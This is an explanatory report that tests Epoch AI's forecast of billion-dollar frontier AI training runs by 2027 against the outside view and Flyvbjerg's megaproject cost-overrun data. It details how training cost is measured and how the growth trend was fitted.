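# Can megaproject cost overruns correct forecasts of billion-dollar AI training runs by 2027?

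## The billion-dollar forecast and the idea of checking it against past projects

In June 2024, researchers at Stanford University and Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI development, published *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). A training run is the computation that produces one AI model, and they estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 every year since 2016. They concluded that if that growth continued, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and only the best-funded organizations could afford them.

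In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) started from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. They put its training run at $40 million, the highest figure for any publicly announced model at the time. If that figure grows 2.4-fold a year for the roughly 3.8 years from March 2023 to the start of 2027, it increases about 28 times, to roughly $1.1 billion. The $40 million covers electricity and the share of the hardware's value that the final run used up, but not researchers' pay or earlier experiments. Cottier and colleagues thought a billion-dollar run might come sooner, partly because their estimates could be too low. They also cited Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

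Railways, tunnels and other large public works tend to cost more than forecast. The question is whether to use these overruns to correct the forecast of billion-dollar AI training runs.

### What a training run consists of

A language model such as GPT-4 is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training is the process of finding good values for them. In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large body of data, and a program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats this stage as the main source of a model's ability and most other techniques as ways of harnessing what pretraining has produced.

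The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grading procedure scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that what models learn at this stage includes solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful, honest and harmless.

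Cost figures differ in how much of this they include. Cottier and colleagues, who studied models published up to the end of 2023, grouped fine-tuning (further training after pretraining) with experiments rather than with the final run. Developers have since come to rely more on this further training. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up in April 2024, roughly when the leading companies turned more of their attention to reinforcement learning. A figure for a complete run in 2026 may therefore include work that the $40 million for GPT-4 leaves out.

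The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it uses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN noted on the discussion forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 30,000 such chips at full speed would need 39 days.

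Training FLOP and spending have grown at different rates because chips have improved. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the computation a dollar buys grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%. At that rate, a developer with a constant budget could have trained a somewhat larger model every year, but developers instead raised their budgets substantially.

Their reason was what AI researchers call scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves fairly predictably as it gets more parameters and training data. Each further improvement is expensive because it takes a multiple of the computation that the previous one took. A company that can predict that a larger run will produce a better model has reason to pay for it if it expects the model to earn the money back. Cottier and colleagues included the same condition, so the growth rate summarizes a long series of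 investment decisions, any of which could have been different.

Companies are still spending more on computation overall. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. But these figures cover the whole company, so it is hard to tell from them how much the largest single run costs. McCandlish, in the report by IT之家, attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, though he also called computation an important basis of research. If that is right, a company can multiply its computing budget and improve its models without multiplying the size of its largest run.

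### Inside view and outside view

The case for checking a forecast against past projects goes back to a report that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote for the US Defense Department's research agency and published as a paper in 1979. The report, *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), separates two kinds of information that a forecaster may have. Case data concern the matter at hand. For a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel, they include the author, the style and the plot. Base-rate data concern how similar cases turned out, such as how novels of that type usually sell. A base rate is how often or how strongly an outcome occurred in a set of past cases. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely on the case data even when these are thin and unreliable, and give the base rate too little weight or none.

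In planning, this habit leads people to underestimate how long their own task will take, or what it will cost, even though they know that similar tasks ran late or over budget. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy. They wrote that wishful thinking explains some of it, but that the error often occurs even when the forecaster is penalized for guessing too low.

Their explanation is partly a matter of probability. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each of these disturbances is unlikely, and a planner who considers them one at a time can reasonably dismiss each one. But if there are ten independent disturbances, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 65%. People have little intuition for how such chances add up. Adding a margin for delays doesn't help much, since the new estimate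 usually stays too close to the original.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students predicted, towards the end of the academic year, when they would finish their honors theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% finished later than predicted. A student could have made a better prediction by asking how late the previous year's students had been.

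Kahneman and Tversky recommended that forecasters ask "how long do such projects usually last?" and start from the answer, rather than from the difficulties that might arise in this project. They called forecasting from the details of the case the internal approach, and forecasting from the record of similar cases the external approach. These are now known as the inside view and the outside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) already used "inside view" in this sense.

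Kahneman had made the mistake himself. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked each member to write down how long the rest would take. The guesses clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox answered that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed between seven and ten years. Fox had known this but had still made a guess in line with everyone else's. The team completed the book eight years later. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke and does not offer it as evidence for the method. He argues only that a well-chosen set of past cases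 gives a rough idea of where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that a forecast based on a project's details is far off.

The team's use of extrapolation bears directly on AI training costs. Its members knew how long two chapters had taken and how many remained, and they estimated two years by assuming the same pace. Kahneman thought this was an error, because the early chapters were the easier ones and the team's commitment was probably at its peak when it wrote them. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, likewise counts extrapolating current trends as part of the inside view.

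### A project estimate and a projected trend

Bent Flyvbjerg, then a planning researcher at Aalborg University in Denmark, compared the estimated and actual costs of large transport projects and turned the outside view into a procedure for correcting new estimates. The British government adopted the procedure in 2004. Planners have since used his data for the Edinburgh tram and for Crossrail, a railway under London, according to Collins in *The outside view*. His data seem like a natural check on the AI forecast because they cover some of the most expensive things people build, and such projects usually cost more than planned. In one study of major projects in 20 countries, nine out of ten did. If a billion-dollar training run is like these projects, the billion-dollar forecast is probably too low.

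Flyvbjerg's data and the AI forecast involve different kinds of prediction. A railway's cost estimate is part of a plan. Engineers know the route and the number of stations, they add up what everything should cost, and a government uses the total to decide whether to build. Years later, someone can compare the final cost with the estimate and express the difference as a percentage. Kahneman and Tversky saw that projects too different to compare by cost can still be compared by the percentage by which they exceeded their budgets. Planning tends to produce estimates that are too low because planners overlook what might go wrong and because promoters, as Flyvbjerg argues, sometimes understate the cost on purpose to get their project approved.

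Cottier and colleagues reached their billion-dollar forecast by estimating what past training runs had cost, calculating how fast the cost had risen, and extending the trend. They did not work from a plan for a particular run, so they had no design to add up and no budget that a developer might later exceed. Because they priced the computing time that each final run had used, their figures already include any excess over what its developer had intended, except for failed attempts, which they counted as development. Unlike the promoter of a railway, they also had nothing to gain from a low number.

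This kind of projection goes wrong when growth speeds up or slows down. Cottier and colleagues named investors' patience and the supply of electric power as the most likely limits. If growth paused for just one of the 3.8 years, the cost would be about $460 million instead of $1.1 billion. That error would be large even for public works, and it would be the opposite of a cost overrun because the forecast would be too high.

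Amodei's April 2024 remark falls somewhere between the two. He ran a company that trains such models and presumably knew what it and its rivals were preparing, so he may have based his figure on actual plans. That would make it closer to an engineer's estimate and more prone to the same errors.

It is less clear whether the extended growth rate belongs to the inside view or the outside view. It looks like the inside view as Kahneman and Flyvbjerg use the term, since it assumes the current pace will continue. But the textbook team extrapolated from two chapters of its own book, whereas Cottier and colleagues had data on 41 models from a range of developers over eight years. That data is a record of outcomes, the sort of evidence Kahneman and Tversky wanted forecasters to use. The terms have also become looser, and according to LessWrong, people now use "outside view" for more than forecasts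 from a class of similar cases.

The simplest outside view, which uses the average cost of past training runs, would fail here. Costs more than double every year, so the next record-breaking run will cost more than any before it. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes without precedent. Kahneman and Tversky had noticed a related difficulty, that long-term forecasts never have a directly relevant distribution of outcomes because those outcomes are still in the future. They suggested adjusting today's distribution for the long-term trend. The forecast then depends on the trend again, and it is uncertain how long the trend will last.

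There may still be a connection, because a run of that size needs buildings, power lines and tens of thousands of chips, which somebody has to plan and pay for much as a government plans and pays for a railway. Do planners' errors on single projects help a forecaster judge how wrong a growth rate extrapolated to 2027 might be?

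## How training cost is measured and how its growth was fitted

There are at least four ways to measure the cost of a training run, and for GPT-4 they give figures from $40 million to $800 million. The date of the first billion-dollar run depends on which measure the forecaster uses, so a forecaster has to know which cost a growth rate describes before judging how wrong its extrapolation might be.

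### Four prices for the same run

The $40 million is GPT-4's amortized training cost. Amortizing a purchase means spreading its price over the time it stays useful. Cottier and colleagues charged the final run for only part of the chips' value because a company can use the same chips to train another model afterwards. By the same measure, Google's Gemini Ultra came second at $30 million.

A simpler method is to multiply the hours of chip time by the price at which cloud companies rent out the chips. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) includes rental-based estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. On average, this method gave costs about twice as high as amortization did. Cottier and colleagues expected it to overestimate what large developers paid, because rental prices include the cloud company's profit and large developers usually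 own their hardware or negotiate a private price.

The two methods' cost estimates for Gemini Ultra differ more than sixfold. Google trained the model on TPUs, chips it designs for its own use, and so avoided the markup that other developers pay to chip sellers such as Nvidia. In the first version of their paper, Cottier and colleagues added that these TPUs had already lost more than half their value by the time Google trained the model.

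Acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the hardware used to train a model. For GPT-4 it was about $800 million, 20 times the amortized cost. Someone has to pay this before training can start, so acquisition cost better indicates who can afford to compete.

Development cost covers the final run, experiments, failed attempts and research staff pay. Cottier and colleagues estimated it for only four models. They put the hardware cost of GPT-4's development at $90 million. Since hardware made up 47–64% of development cost across the four models, GPT-4's total was probably between $140 million and $190 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to Stanford HAI. That fits the development cost better than the $40 million for the final run.

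The table below starts from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and extends each measure at the growth rate that Cottier and colleagues fitted for it. They did not fit a rate for development cost, so that row uses the rate for amortized cost.

| Measure | What it covers | GPT-4 | Growth per year | Trend reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized training cost | Value the hardware loses during the final run, plus electricity | $40 million | 2.4-fold | November 2026 |
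| Cloud rental | Final run at the rental price of the chips | $78 million | 2.5-fold | End of 2025 |
| Development cost | Final run, experiments, failed attempts and research staff | $140–190 million | 2.4-fold (borrowed) | First half of 2025 |
| Acquisition cost | Full purchase price of the training hardware | $800 million | 2.5-fold | Mid-2023 |

The dates in the four rows span more than three years, although the rows describe the same industry and nearly the same growth. Whether Dario Amodei's remark about a billion-dollar run in 2024 fits the trend depends on which cost he meant. Cottier and colleagues took him to mean amortized cost, which would put his date about two years ahead of their trend. If he meant development cost, his remark was roughly in line with the trend, which gives $680–920 million for the end of 2024.

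Cottier and colleagues give all their figures in 2023 dollars, adjusted with the US consumer price index, according to Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024). A billion dollars in the forecast is therefore somewhat more than a billion in 2026 dollars. The difference hardly affects the forecast date, since if prices rose by 10%, a run would reach a billion current dollars about six weeks before it reached a billion 2023 dollars.

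### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

To calculate amortized cost, Cottier and colleagues started with the price of a chip. For Nvidia's chips, they took the earliest price they could find and multiplied it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, including processors, memory and the manufacturer's markup, and by 1.23 to cover the network that connects the servers. This brings a $15,000 Nvidia A100 to about $31,000.

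Google does not sell its TPUs, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues based a low estimate on the cost of manufacturing such a chip and a high estimate on the price of an Nvidia chip with similar performance. For the TPU v4, which was used to train Gemini Ultra, the estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100, and the researchers used the geometric mean, about $5,200. Because the two estimates are so far apart, the costs of Google's models are the least certain in the data.

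The next step is depreciation. A chip loses value mainly because newer chips do the same work for less money. Cottier and colleagues therefore wrote down older hardware by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which they assumed chips to improve:

value at the start of the run = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

After one year, hardware keeps about 72% of its price. The cost of the run is then the part of the remaining value that disappears while the run lasts:

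hardware cost of the run ≈ value at the start × 0.32 × length of the run in years

The 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10, which converts the yearly rate from powers of ten into a continuous rate of loss. In practice, Cottier and colleagues used the value of one chip and the total chip-hours, because they could estimate chip-hours more often than the length of the run. The formula is approximate and gives a loss of 32% for a year-long run, when the exact figure is 28%. Most runs are much shorter, which makes the error negligible.

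GPT-4 was trained on $800 million of hardware, but the training run cost roughly $40 million. OpenAI has not published which chips it used, but they were most likely A100s, which came out in May 2020. Cottier and colleagues allowed another 90 days for delivery. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 after a run of 90 to 100 days (Lee, 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). The run therefore began around May 2022, when the hardware was about 1.75 years old and worth about $455 million. At a depreciation rate of about 0.32 per year, the hardware lost about 8.4% of that value over a 95-day run, or about $38 million. Electricity brings the total to roughly $40 million.

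The depreciation rate is an assumption, but it has little effect on the results. A faster rate lowers the hardware's value at the start of the run but increases the share of that value lost during the run, and these effects partly cancel. When Cottier and colleagues tried rates between 0.10 and 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, the estimated costs changed by 10–15% on average, and the growth rate of costs did not change significantly. More recent chips have stayed within that range. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 orders of magnitude.

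The method charges a run only for the hours in which the chips work on it. If a developer's chips stand idle for a month before training begins, the developer bears the loss in value, but that month's depreciation is not charged to any model. Such a delay would be a cost overrun in a construction project, but here it slightly lowers the measured cost because the hardware is older and cheaper when the run starts.

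### Experiments, failed attempts and staff

Before a company starts its final training run, it trains smaller versions of the model, tests different designs, and sometimes abandons a run and starts again. Cottier and colleagues assumed that this work brings the total computation to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. The $90 million figure for GPT-4's hardware cost was calculated using this factor.

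Cottier and colleagues had only a few cases from which to estimate the ratio of total computation to that of the final run. The smaller versions of GPT-3 added about 14% to the computation of the main run, which must be too low because it leaves out failures and other experiments. BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers trained in 2022, used about 63% of its computation on smaller models, so its total was about 2.7 times the final run. The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, put their total at roughly twice the final run. Cottier and colleagues set the upper limit at 4 because they thought it plausible that a developer would need several large experiments first, but they did not base it on a particular model.

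Staff costs are even harder to estimate from outside. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in each model's technical report, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra, then guessed how much of their time they had spent on the model. For most models they assumed between 5% and 80%. They put typical pay at $330,000 a year, including company shares. On these assumptions, staff accounted for 29–49% of development cost, or 19–33% without the shares.

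Evidence from 2026 suggests that final runs are a smaller share of the total than the factor of 2.2 implies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of the final runs behind companies' released models with the companies' total spending on computing for research and development. The final runs made up 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, so total spending was about 10, 8 and 4 times the cost of the final runs. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

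The two sets of factors measure slightly different things. A company's total includes research for later models and models it never releases, while Cottier and colleagues tried to isolate the work behind one model. Denain and Wu also note that they compared dollars and that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the imbalance in FLOP may be smaller. Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 is uncertain because it comes from press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread part of the expense over.

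Even so, a company in OpenAI's position could spend a billion dollars on computing for research and development in a year when all its final training runs together cost about $100 million. News that a developer has spent a billion dollars on training may well refer to the larger figure, but Cottier and colleagues forecast the smaller one.

### How the growth rate was fitted

Cottier and colleagues started with a database of 796 notable AI systems. They kept the 276 that appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training FLOP. From these they selected the models that were among the ten largest by training FLOP when they came out. The final data contained 41 models.

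They then fitted a log-linear regression. If cost grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm forms a straight line when plotted against time. The regression finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope was 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which means that cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (10^0.38), with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The R-squared was 0.58, meaning that the line accounts for 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost. Two models from the same year can therefore differ widely in cost.

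Other ways of calculating the costs gave similar or somewhat faster growth. Using cloud rental prices for 36 models, Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew 2.5-fold a year (interval 2.1 to 3.1). When they left out the models that Google had trained on TPUs, growth rose to 3.0-fold a year (interval 2.4 to 3.7) and the R-squared rose to 0.77. Only 22 models remained, but the difference is statistically significant. A reader who distrusts the estimated TPU prices has some reason to prefer the faster rate, at which costs reach a billion dollars in early 2026. But leaving Google out removes one of the largest developers from a forecast about the largest runs.

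The first version of the paper by Cottier and colleagues, from May 2024, gave slightly different numbers, and their online summary still contains several of them. That version had 45 models and an R-squared of 0.61, and it put growth at 2.9-fold without TPUs and 2.6-fold by rental price. The main result was 2.4-fold in both versions, but the interval was originally 2.0 to 3.1 and is now 2.0 to 2.9. The older interval has a confidence level of 95% and the newer one 90%, so the narrower range does not mean that the estimate has become more precise. At 95%, the newer fit would give about 1.9 to 3.1.

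### How the choice of models affects the fit

Cottier and colleagues selected the largest models because they wanted to measure how the cost of the largest runs had grown. But the cost of a run depends mostly on its size, so selecting models by size is close to selecting them by cost. A model could enter the data only if it was larger than all but nine of the models before it, and that threshold can only rise. Even if developers' budgets had stayed the same on average, the selected models would have become more expensive over time, because more models came out and some were unusually large.

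Comparing record holders is a way to check how much the rising threshold matters, since the most expensive model of its time would be in the data under any threshold. In the first version of the paper, Cottier and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, cost $600,000 to train, the highest cost up to 2017. From AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the record rose about 67-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. This is a little slower than the fitted rate but well within its interval, so the rising threshold is unlikely to account for most of the growth.

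Cottier and colleagues found similar growth rates when they selected the top 3, 5 or 20 models at release instead of the top 10. Growth was slower when they selected models by how far they stood above the general trend in training FLOP. They think this method sets an artificial floor that excludes many of the earlier, cheaper models, which flattens the fitted line.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, published in January 2023, had the same problem. In its database, training cost grew about 3.1-fold a year across all 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, but only 1.6-fold a year across the 25 "large-scale" systems since late 2015, which used far more computation than was usual at the time. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were so expensive for their time that they raised the early end of the large-scale trend line, which lowered the estimated growth rate.

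The choice between these two rates would have moved the forecast by about seven years. The most expensive system in that analysis was Google's Minerva, released in June 2022, which cost $3.27 million to train. That cost would have reached a billion dollars in mid-2027 if it had grown 3.1-fold a year, or in late 2034 at 1.6-fold. Epoch AI concluded at the time that spending on the largest runs was growing more slowly than spending on AI systems in general. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4, whose training run cost 12 times as much as Minerva's on the later estimate, although part of that increase comes from the change of method.

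The 2023 analysis also contained a forecast that relied partly on its author's judgment. It started from $380 million at the beginning of 2025 and assumed growth of 1.6-fold a year, which takes the largest run to a billion dollars in early 2027. The 2.4-fold trend from GPT-4 reaches a billion dollars at almost exactly the same time. This agreement is not evidence for either growth rate, because the higher starting point makes up for the slower growth, and a billion-dollar run at the end of 2026 would be compatible with both. By the start of 2030, the forecast with 1.6-fold growth reaches about $3.8 billion and the 2.4-fold trend about $15 billion.

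### When the trend reaches a billion dollars

A billion dollars is 25 times GPT-4's $40 million. If costs multiply by g each year, they take ln 25 / ln g years to grow that much. At g = 2.4, costs starting from March 2023 reach a billion dollars after 3.7 years, in November 2026. At 2.0, the lower end of the interval, they take 4.6 years, until late 2027. At 2.9, the upper end, they take 3.0 years, until early 2026. The uncertainty in the growth rate alone therefore spreads the date over more than a year and a half.

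The starting figure is a larger source of error. Cottier and colleagues estimated how far off each input might be, from the price of a chip to the number of chip-hours, and combined these errors in a simulation. With 90% confidence, the true amortized cost should lie between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate for a model trained on Nvidia's chips, and between 0.2 and 5 times for one trained on TPUs. At 2.4-fold annual growth, an error by a factor of three moves the date when the trend reaches $1 billion by 1.3 years, and a factor of four moves it by 1.6. Starting from GPT-4, the trend reached $1 billion in spring 2025 if the model cost $160 million, but won't until spring 2028 if it cost $12 million.

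Cottier and colleagues could compare their estimates with reported costs for only two models, and the amortized estimate was too low for both. According to its developers' logbook, OPT-175B ran for 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The amortized estimate was $700,000. The rental estimate of $1.5 million was closer, perhaps because an hourly rate resembles a rental price. For BLOOM, the project's budget and energy use suggest the final run cost about $1.2 million, compared with an amortized estimate of $800,000 to $900,000. Both models cost far less than GPT-4, so they are only weak evidence for Cottier and colleagues' suspicion that the $40 million estimate for GPT-4 is too low.

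GPT-4's cost estimate may instead be too high. It is the highest of 41 uncertain estimates, and the highest in such a group is more likely to be too high than too low, because overestimating a model's cost moves it up the ranking.

These errors affect the growth rate much less. If every estimate is half the true cost, the whole line is too low but its slope is correct. Random errors in individual estimates mostly cancel out across 41 models. Errors that change over time would be more serious, for example if TPU prices were too low for recent models but not for older ones. That may be why leaving out Google's models changes the growth rate.

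Record costs also do not rise smoothly. Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4, the most expensive model, rather than from the fitted line, which describes the average of the selected models. Their forecast therefore holds only if the record holder stays as far above the average as GPT-4 was. Growing 2.4-fold a year, the record would have reached about $80 million by the end of 2023, but no later model in the data exceeded GPT-4's $40 million. If growth resumed from $40 million at the start of 2024, the record would reach $1 billion in September 2027 instead of November 2026. Longer pauses have happened. In Epoch AI's 2023 estimates, AlphaGo Zero held the record for about four years.

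### Why the interval is not a prediction interval

The interval of 2.0 to 2.9 measures how precisely 41 scattered points determine the slope of a straight line. Extrapolating from GPT-4's cost at these two growth rates gives a range of about $560 million to $2.3 billion for the largest run at the start of 2027. This range is not a 90% confidence interval for that run's cost, because the calculation treats GPT-4's cost as known exactly and every later record as lying exactly on the trend.

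A prediction interval, the range in which a future observation should fall, must also account for those errors. If the errors in GPT-4's cost and in the growth rate are independent, together they widen the range to about $280 million to $5.3 billion. This range still doesn't account for the unevenness of the records.

The range is wider still for a model picked at random from the ten largest. The R-squared is 0.58 and the models are spread fairly evenly over the eight years, so a point typically lies 0.7 to 0.8 orders of magnitude from the line, or a factor of five to six. A 90% prediction interval for such a model would run from a fifteenth or twentieth of the fitted cost to 15 or 20 times that cost. The most expensive model should be more predictable, since it is by definition near the top of the scatter. It is hard to say how much more predictable from 41 models, because few of them were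 ever the most expensive.

All these intervals also assume that the true growth rate is constant, so they don't allow for a change in the trend after 2023, a possibility that matters more the further ahead one forecasts. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, well outside the original interval. Treating 2.9 as the upper limit would therefore have been too confident. The newer figure may not contradict the 2024 result, though, because it appears alongside a trend for language models since 2020 and probably describes a narrower and more recent group. At 3.5-fold annual growth from GPT-4's $40 million, training costs would reach a billion dollars in the autumn of 2025.

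### The authors' limitations and their case for continued growth

Cottier and colleagues relied on public information, and they warn that this may have left gaps or biases in their data. Developers that publish nothing about their hardware or the length of their runs are hard to include, and if the most secretive developers also train the largest models, the data will miss the runs that matter most. The cost estimates omit the data center building and its staff, the interest on loans for the hardware, and the purchase of training data. These omissions make the figures too low, but they bias the growth rate only if the omitted costs have grown faster or slower than the rest.

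Cottier and colleagues also caution that their trend may not hold for some kinds of AI, such as language models, and that rapid innovation could make hardware and software more efficient in ways that past data do not show. These gains could raise or lower costs, because a developer that needs less computation for a given result can save the money or spend it on a better model.

Electricity was one constraint that Cottier and colleagues tried to quantify. The power needed for the largest runs had grown 2.2-fold a year, and Gemini Ultra needed about 35 megawatts. If that growth continued, the run using the most power would draw a gigawatt in 2028. The ten largest power plants in the United States have capacities of 3 to 7 gigawatts. Cottier and colleagues expected that regulation and logistics might delay the power supply, but they did not estimate the delay or adjust their cost forecast for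 it. By their projections, a billion-dollar run would come before a gigawatt run, so it would need a very large power supply but not an unprecedented one.

Cottier and colleagues expected the growth in training costs to continue mainly because it had already been rapid and exponential for eight years. They wrote that this made it "unlikely to stall in the next few years". They also cited the belief in parts of the industry that the next runs would be worth the money. These are reasonable grounds for a forecast of three or four years, but the first is a general claim about how long exponential growth tends to last. Cottier and colleagues did not compare their trend with others that had once grown as fast.

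## How far large projects exceed their cost estimates

Using Flyvbjerg's figures to adjust a forecast of AI training costs requires knowing what they measure and how much a few extreme overruns raise the average.

### What counts as an overrun

Cost overrun is the actual cost of a project divided by its estimated cost, minus one. A tunnel estimated at $100 million that cost $128 million has an overrun of 28%. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) add in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that both costs must be in constant prices, so that general inflation doesn't count as an overrun. The estimate must also be the budget at the decision to build, when a parliament, public authority or company board formally approved the project. Both figures usually exclude interest on loans.

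The choice of baseline estimate can greatly change the size of a cost overrun. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) gives the example of the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869. The canal cost 20 times its earliest estimate, an overrun of 1,900%, but three times the estimate from the year before construction began, an overrun of 200%. According to Social Science Space's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why* (2023), Flyvbjerg later put Suez at the top of a list of overruns, at 1,900%. That figure evidently uses the earliest estimate rather than the baseline he recommends.

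Project promoters can use the same effect to make an overrun look smaller. London won the 2012 Olympics in 2005 with a cost estimate that the organizers roughly doubled two years later. When the final cost was slightly below the new budget, the organizers announced that the Games had come in under budget, as Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier (2016) point out in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016*. Measured from the bid, the overrun was 76% in constant prices, or 108% with inflation included.

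### Transport projects and the Olympic Games

The 2002 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues covered 258 railways, bridges, tunnels and roads in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. Of these projects, 86% cost more than estimated, and the average overrun across all 258 was 28%. Railways averaged 45%, bridges and tunnels 34%, and roads 20%. Individual projects varied a lot around these averages, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points for the whole sample and 62 for bridges and tunnels. The researchers found no sign that estimates had improved over the 70 years their data covered.

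Larger samples have since given lower figures. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) reports average cost overruns of 34% for 540 rail projects and 16% for 2,250 roads. Of these, 71% of the rail projects and 58% of the roads went over budget, so the well-known claim that nine out of ten transport projects do so no longer fits Flyvbjerg's own database. As in the 2002 figures, though, costs exceeded estimates on average, and rail projects overran by more than roads.

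The Olympic Games have a much worse record. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found usable figures for 23 Games between 1968 and 2024, and all 23 exceeded the budget in the host's bid. The average overrun was 159% and the median 118%. Montreal had the largest, at 720% in 1976, while Beijing in 2008 and Pyeongchang in 2018 went over by only 2%. These figures exclude roads, airports and hotels, which often cost more than the Games themselves. Budzier and Flyvbjerg suspect that the fixed opening date contributes to the overruns, because organizers who run into trouble can't postpone the event and have to spend more instead.

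Conclusions from a small sample can also go out of date quickly, as they did for the Olympics. Shortly before the 2016 Rio Games, Flyvbjerg and colleagues expected them to cost $4.6 billion, 51% over budget, and thought that a program for passing on knowledge between host cities had reduced overruns. Eight years later, Budzier and Flyvbjerg put Rio's cost at $23.6 billion, 352% over budget, and concluded that the program had failed.

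### Twenty-five types of project

In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner published average overruns for 25 types of project. Budzier and Flyvbjerg's 2024 version is nearly identical and includes the number of projects of each type. The table below shows about half of the types.

| Project type | Projects | Mean overrun | On budget or below | More than 50% over |
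|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% | 48% |
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Dams | 334 | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 9% | 42% |
| Buildings | 310 | 52% | 29% | 25% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| Mining | 886 | 27% | 51% | 16% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Wind power | 82 | 13% | 45% | 7% |
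| Power transmission | 54 | 5% | 63% | 4% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

According to the extracts in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, the book's figures exclude inflation and are measured from the last estimate before the go-ahead. They would be higher, sometimes several times higher, if measured from an earlier estimate.

An overall average overrun is not useful because it depends heavily on the share of IT projects, which make up 46% of the roughly 11,700 projects in the full list. The mean overrun is about 50% with IT projects and 30% without them. The differences between project types are far larger, from 1% for solar farms, which consist of many identical panels, to 120% for nuclear plants.

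The mean overrun is also higher than the typical one. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes* gives a mean overrun of 95% and a median of 47% for 128 nuclear plants with pressurized-water reactors, the most common kind. Some very large overruns raised the mean. Of the 128 plants, 97% cost more than planned.

Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues found a similar pattern in electricity projects. More than 75% of the 401 dams, power plants and transmission lines they studied, built between 1936 and 2014, went over budget, according to Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*.

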